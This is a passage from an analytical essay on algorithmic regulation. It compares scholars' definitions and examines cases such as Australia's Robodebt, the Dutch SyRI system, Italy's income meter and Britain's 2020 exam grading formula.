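In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung gave "algorithmic regulation" a definition that many academics have since used. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) restate it in *Algorithmic regulation* as the sustained and deliberate use of algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. Unlike O'Reilly's four conditions, which describe a system that succeeds, Yeung's definition doesn't require success, periodic review or rules that change, so an ordinary speed camera can qualify. A failure of algorithmic regulation in Yeung's sense is therefore not always evidence against O'Reilly's proposal.

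Yeung divides these systems into eight types, based on three two-way choices. According to the abstract in The Living Library, the standard of behaviour may be fixed or adaptive, monitoring may use historical data or predictions, and enforcement may be automatic or take the form of a recommendation. The table illustrates each type with an invented example about speeding.

| Standard | Monitoring | Enforcement | Example |
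|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Historic | Automatic | A camera system fines every driver who exceeds 60 mph |
| Fixed | Historic | Advisory | The camera flags the car and an officer decides |
| Fixed | Predictive | Automatic | Software slows a car that is likely to exceed 60 mph |
| Fixed | Predictive | Advisory | Police receive a list of drivers likely to exceed 60 mph |
| Adaptive | Historic | Automatic | The limit changes with traffic and the system fines anyone who broke it |
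| Adaptive | Historic | Advisory | The limit changes and an officer reviews each violation |
| Adaptive | Predictive | Automatic | The limit changes and software slows a car that is likely to break it |
| Adaptive | Predictive | Advisory | The limit changes and police receive a list of likely offenders |

The eight-type classification separates cases that Morozov treats together. Operation Corral, the 1965 check on number plates, used a fixed list of past offences and alerted a patrol. O'Reilly's variable speed limit with automatic tickets has an adaptive standard, responds to violations that have already happened and enforces the rule automatically. Morozov's imagined phone, which warns its owner before an unwise act, is predictive and advisory. These features also raise different objections. An adaptive standard raises the question of who may change a rule, prediction can burden people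 for things they haven't done, and automatic enforcement removes the official who might have listened to an excuse. A critic could therefore accept some of the eight types and reject others.

Ulbricht and Yeung test the definition against a set of new studies and find it too narrow in places. Two United Nations tools, Haze Gazer and CycloMon, display maps of haze and cyclones without making decisions, but choices about the data affect what officials see and probably what they do. Security systems that flag people for closer checks fall somewhere between advice and punishment. The definition also largely takes the data as given, although somebody has to collect and prepare them. Ulbricht and Yeung keep the concept as a "skeleton" for others to fill in. Unlike O'Reilly, they use "algorithmic regulation" to mean the regulation of algorithms as well as regulation by them.

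The review discusses a study by Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht that covers Uber, O'Reilly's favourite example. The study finds that the app's measurements and the threat of exclusion make it almost impossible for drivers to break its rules, although Uber says they are autonomous. O'Reilly had judged Uber by passengers' experience. The review also reports that Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in 2019 that digital tools were helping to dismantle the welfare state and shift responsibility onto individuals. His warning is close to Morozov's prediction, but the review cites neither Morozov nor O'Reilly, so the resemblance is not evidence of Morozov's influence.

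### Choosing the goal and keeping to it

O'Reilly's 2017 rewrite of his chapter allowed for debate over objectives, but that leaves open who takes part and how the result reaches the software. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at MIT, tries to answer both questions in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). He quotes O'Reilly's four conditions in full, agrees with them, and adds that choosing the outcome is itself a hard problem. Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person supervises an automated system, as a pilot watches an autopilot. Such supervision is enough when everybody wants the same thing, such as a safe landing. When a system affects people with competing interests, Rahwan argues, society must agree on which values to trade against each other, who benefits and who loses. For instance, a self-driving car that gives priority to its passengers may put pedestrians at greater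 risk.

Rahwan and his colleagues collected more than 30 million decisions through a public survey about how self-driving cars should act in moral dilemmas. Rahwan also suggests analysing social media for people's reactions, using mathematical methods to combine their preferences, and appointing auditors to run test cases on the software and observe what it does. An audit can fail if the software detects the test and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

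This directly answers the objection about ends, although Rahwan does not cite Morozov. It would let the public help decide what a ministry should spend to save a life. But counting preferences doesn't settle a dispute. If 55 per cent of people would protect passengers first and 45 per cent would protect pedestrians, someone must still decide whether the majority may impose the risk on people who don't own a car. Rahwan accepts the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that the public cannot master every policy question, and asks it instead to shape the values by which experts are judged. That requires institutions with power over the experts, which Rahwan calls for but does not design.

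Even when people agree on a goal, pursuing it can go wrong once software has to measure it. In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) start from what they call a social machine, in which people perform some of the steps, often without knowing its purpose. In one online game, for example, players labelled pictures by guessing which word a stranger would use for each one. The game's inventors estimated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month.

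Reputation systems such as Uber's are social machines too. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call such a system autonomous if it acts to maximise some quantity and none of its participants controls it. They take its goal to be that quantity, which may not be what its designers wanted, and quote Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Credit scores, for example, began as a way to streamline banks' decisions and ended up changing how consumers behave.

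The goal can also drift when rewards depend on what everyone else does. Suppose a delivery company gives a bonus to the fastest tenth of its drivers. They all speed up, still only a tenth get the bonus, and the roads become more dangerous. In a chapter for Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues' *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017), Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken suggest that cheating is harder when regulators can process large amounts of data and need not rely on a few key indicators. The extra data might expose the speeding, but Lodge and Mennicken add that bots can feed a system false information and that it may find patterns nobody understands.

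Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite O'Reilly and Yeung but not Morozov, and they are somewhat unfair to O'Reilly. They list only three of his conditions, omitting the periodic review of whether the algorithms still work as intended. They also say his proposal would "definitely" be the kind of autonomous system they fear, one that scores citizens, although his chapter recommends ratings for services such as taxis and restaurants.

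Their idea of "gravitational pull" nevertheless shows why a review might come too late. The more people join a scoring system, the harder it is to stay out. If 10 of 100 people applying for a flat show the landlord a score, the landlord can infer little from a missing one. If 95 show one, the landlord will suspect the other five of hiding something. Morozov had made the same point in 2013 about people who refuse to share fitness records with insurers. This pull also weakens his proposal that people refuse to track themselves, because refusing does them the most harm once nearly everyone else has joined.

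## How well did the essay anticipate the use of AI in government?

Morozov predicted whom governments would watch better than he predicted what would go wrong. Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch system SyRI, two of the best-documented cases, both looked for fraud or overpayment among people who relied on public support, much as he expected. He called such systems "terrifyingly efficient", but Robodebt was badly wrong about what people owed. Neither system was artificial intelligence in the current sense. Robodebt took an average, and the Dutch government said SyRI used a simple decision tree.

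### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to find people who might have been overpaid benefits. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved compensation for the victims, describes the procedure. Software took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of a period, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported when claiming. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so was given a debt, which the government could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

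Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her income appears to be A$1,000 a fortnight, even while she was earning nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$400, so the system would bill her A$5,200 for the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

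In an earlier ruling, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem, because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

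Robodebt used a fixed formula, not a feedback system, and met at most one of O'Reilly's four conditions. The government did have a desired outcome, since it expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. But the formula stayed the same however many false debts it produced. O'Reilly could fairly say that a working feedback loop would have exposed the error early, provided that it measured something like the number of debts overturned on appeal. If it had measured dollars recovered, the scheme would have looked like a success.

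In late 2014, before the software ran, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the idea, had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". This fits Morozov's remark that algorithmic regulation is "perfect for enforcing the austerity agenda", though people were responsible for the deception, which didn't require an algorithm.

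Claimants could contest a debt, but they had to disprove a figure that the government had never properly established. Some appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The government kept using it anyway, so the appeals helped individuals without changing the rule. O'Reilly's periodic review has the opposite problem, since it could change a rule without helping the individuals already harmed by it.

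The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) tried to connect the two. It recommended that officials tell senior staff about important tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also called for better ways for front-line staff to report problems, a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and a body to audit such systems. It asked departments to open their algorithms to independent experts, which is close to the open code that Lambert Strether had found missing from O'Reilly's chapter.

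In 2021 the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunding what it had collected. The royal commission then uncovered documents that supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared. No court tried that claim, but in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. It covers relatives who became ill after a death that a debt had contributed to. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people will share A$475 million of the settlement.

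SBS News puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. Many of those debts were never collectable, so the refunds and settlements alone give a better idea of what the government paid. They came to about A$1.4 billion, most of what it had hoped to save.

Morozov's essay gives little warning of a failure as crude as Robodebt. He did mention that Google had overestimated flu infections, but in most of his examples the technology produces accurate results. He retells the story of a father who learned of his daughter's pregnancy from a coupon, because the retailer Target had correctly interpreted her shopping. Morozov feared that the state would know too much about its citizens. Under Robodebt, the state used false income figures and made people prove them wrong.

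### Italy's income meter

Italy's income meter, the essay's own example of automated tax enforcement, fared worse politically than Robodebt. The government suspended it in 2018, and it fell out of use. A ministry decree revived it in May 2024, but members of the governing coalition objected, and the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, suspended it again within days. The government later limited the method to cases with large gaps between spending and declared income.

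Much like Robodebt, the meter compared two sets of records and left the taxpayer to explain the difference. It wasn't a feedback system either, since its results did not change its rules. But it applied to taxpayers in general, and they had defenders in the cabinet. The contrast with Australia suggests a broader version of Morozov's complaint about the very rich, that a government will drop a tool sooner when the people being monitored are politically powerful. Two cases can't establish that, and the governments differed in other ways.

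### SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It had a legal basis from January 2014, half a year before Morozov's essay. In an earlier project that began in 2005, officials checked the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities by comparing records that included their water consumption. Some of what Morozov warned could happen to welfare claimants was therefore already happening, and he could have used a stronger example than smartcards at the gym.

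The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI let public bodies combine 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. An agency replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each suspicious circumstance, with more for rarer ones, and flagged a potential hit when the total passed a set threshold. The agency then restored the names, and government analysts decided whether to issue a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating.

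On paper, SyRI came closer to O'Reilly's conditions than Robodebt did. By law, participating bodies had to say what became of each risk report, and the minister had to use their answers to evaluate the model, which analysts could then adjust. The measurement was hardly real-time, since the bodies had up to 20 months to reply.

It is much less clear that anyone learned from the results. In a written answer printed in the Dutch lower house's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Tweede Kamer, 2018), the government said that SyRI had produced 137 risk reports in the town of Capelle aan den IJssel, leading to 41 addresses for investigation. It did not say how many of those cases involved fraud. The widely quoted finding that 62 of 113 files in the same town showed no violation came from a separate project that did not use SyRI to select its cases. DutchNews.nl (2019) cited a newspaper report that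 it was unclear whether SyRI had found any fraud in four other areas.

The government also told parliament that it could no longer reconstruct the whole Capelle procedure because it had destroyed the data as the law required. Two of O'Reilly's safeguards, limits on stored data and records open to audit, conflicted in this case. Officials could have met both aims by deleting the names but keeping totals, such as the number of people flagged and the number found to have broken a rule.

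The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and such selective checking can bias the feedback a model learns from. Suppose that 2 per cent of households in each of two districts break a benefit rule. Inspectors visit 500 randomly chosen homes, all in the poorer district, and find ten offenders. A model that learns from these results will rate the poorer district as riskier and direct inspectors back to it. A Dutch data protection officer quoted by Lighthouse Reports (2024) made the same criticism of other neighbourhood projects: "We will find fraud here because we have looked."

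Bias of this kind is the other harm Morozov largely missed. He argued that sensors can't detect injustice, but not that a model might add to it by treating one group as more suspect than another. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that officials had profiled dozens of low-income Dutch neighbourhoods with methods much like SyRI's. Having a baby while single and on welfare could count as a sign of risk. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authority had used dual nationality as one of its criteria for likely fraud, and connects the controversy over such profiling to a scandal about childcare benefits.

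A person could hardly contest a SyRI report, because the government didn't have to reveal that it existed. A report could stay in a register for two years. The consequences were milder than Robodebt's, since a report could only prompt an investigation, and people could appeal against any penalty that followed. The government kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters couldn't adapt to it. It withheld the model even from the judges, so they couldn't check whether SyRI was the simple decision tree the government described.

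Campaign groups, a trade union and two individuals challenged the law, and in February 2020 the court struck down the parts that governed SyRI. It held that the system was too opaque to justify its intrusion into private life. It found a risk of bias, and that outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

### Cars, insurance and scores

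Morozov expected cars to become instruments of law enforcement. He wrote that European officials had considered requiring a device that would let the police stop any new car remotely. The European Union has so far chosen a milder measure, intelligent speed assistance, which every new car sold there has needed since July 2024. The system reads the speed limit from road signs or maps, and when a driver exceeds it, either warns the driver or eases back the accelerator. Drivers can override it or turn it off. It monitors all drivers alike, and the rules don't require the car to report anyone, so there is no penalty to appeal against. It also leaves speed limits unchanged, whereas O'Reilly wanted them revised on the basis of measurements.

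Morozov's warning about insurance was closer to what happened. He quoted Jim Farley, then a senior Ford executive, who said in 2014 that the company knew when drivers broke the law but didn't supply the data to anyone. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling data on people's driving, without their proper consent, to agencies whose reports insurers used to set prices. Morozov had expected people to pay more for refusing to be tracked. If the commission was right, many General Motors drivers never had a real chance to refuse. Insurers can use such data to adjust prices in a feedback loop, but drivers who don't know about the data can't dispute it.

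China's social credit system supports the essay's predictions less than its reputation suggests. The system is a collection of records and blacklists, many of which concern companies. It has no single national score for every citizen, although many Western accounts described one. Some cities have tried scoring their residents. One of the best-known blacklists names people who have failed to obey court judgments, and it can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. The blacklists resemble Morozov's prediction in one respect, because a failure in one part of life brings a penalty in another.

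The EU's AI Act also restricts that transfer. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The first part of the ban addresses almost exactly what Morozov had warned of, ratings "erasing whatever differences exist between social domains". That part does not cover a passenger's rating of an Uber driver, which stays within the service. The ban would not have stopped Robodebt, which calculated debts without scoring anyone's behaviour.

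### AI in ministries

Governments have since given AI a more visible role. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement and promised that it would rid public tenders of corruption. This is as clear a case of solutionism as any in the essay. But Diella was aimed at corruption among officials and the companies bidding for contracts, the kind of institutional misconduct that Morozov thought algorithmic regulation would neglect. The decree on the appointment made Rama responsible for Diella, so Albanians could still hold a politician accountable.

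The US Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut spending, built an AI tool to select federal rules for repeal. A presentation from that July proposed eliminating about half of some 200,000 rules. This would revise rules faster but without the measurements O'Reilly called for, since a target for the number of rules removed does not measure whether roads or banks have become safer. Agencies must still normally invite public comment before repealing a regulation, and opponents can sue.

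### Did politics die?

Near the end of his essay, Morozov predicts a regime in which "technology corporations and government bureaucrats call all the shots". Britain's 2020 exam results are good evidence against this. The pandemic had closed schools, so England's exams regulator, Ofqual, graded students with a formula that drew on their schools' past results. The formula lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and within days the government abandoned the formula and let the teachers' grades stand.

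The formula had largely achieved Ofqual's aim of keeping the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. But it could limit an excellent student's grade because their school had a history of poor results. The students objected to Ofqual's aim as well as to the calculation, so a system designed to settle grades technically led to a public argument about what grading should achieve.

Robodebt also became a political issue, but far more slowly. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but it ran for almost three more years. The class action began in 2019 with Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The royal commission followed a change of government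 in 2022. The court expects the last individually assessed claimants to be paid by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. British students all received their results on the same day and could see that they shared a grievance, whereas Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time, and many felt ashamed to get one.

The lawsuits also dealt with narrower questions than those Morozov wanted people to debate. The Hague court agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud, and ruled only on whether the law protected privacy well enough. The Australian case concerned whether the government had a legal basis for its debts and what it owed the people it had wronged. Neither court was responsible for deciding how much effort a state should put into pursuing benefit claimants rather than wealthy tax avoiders.
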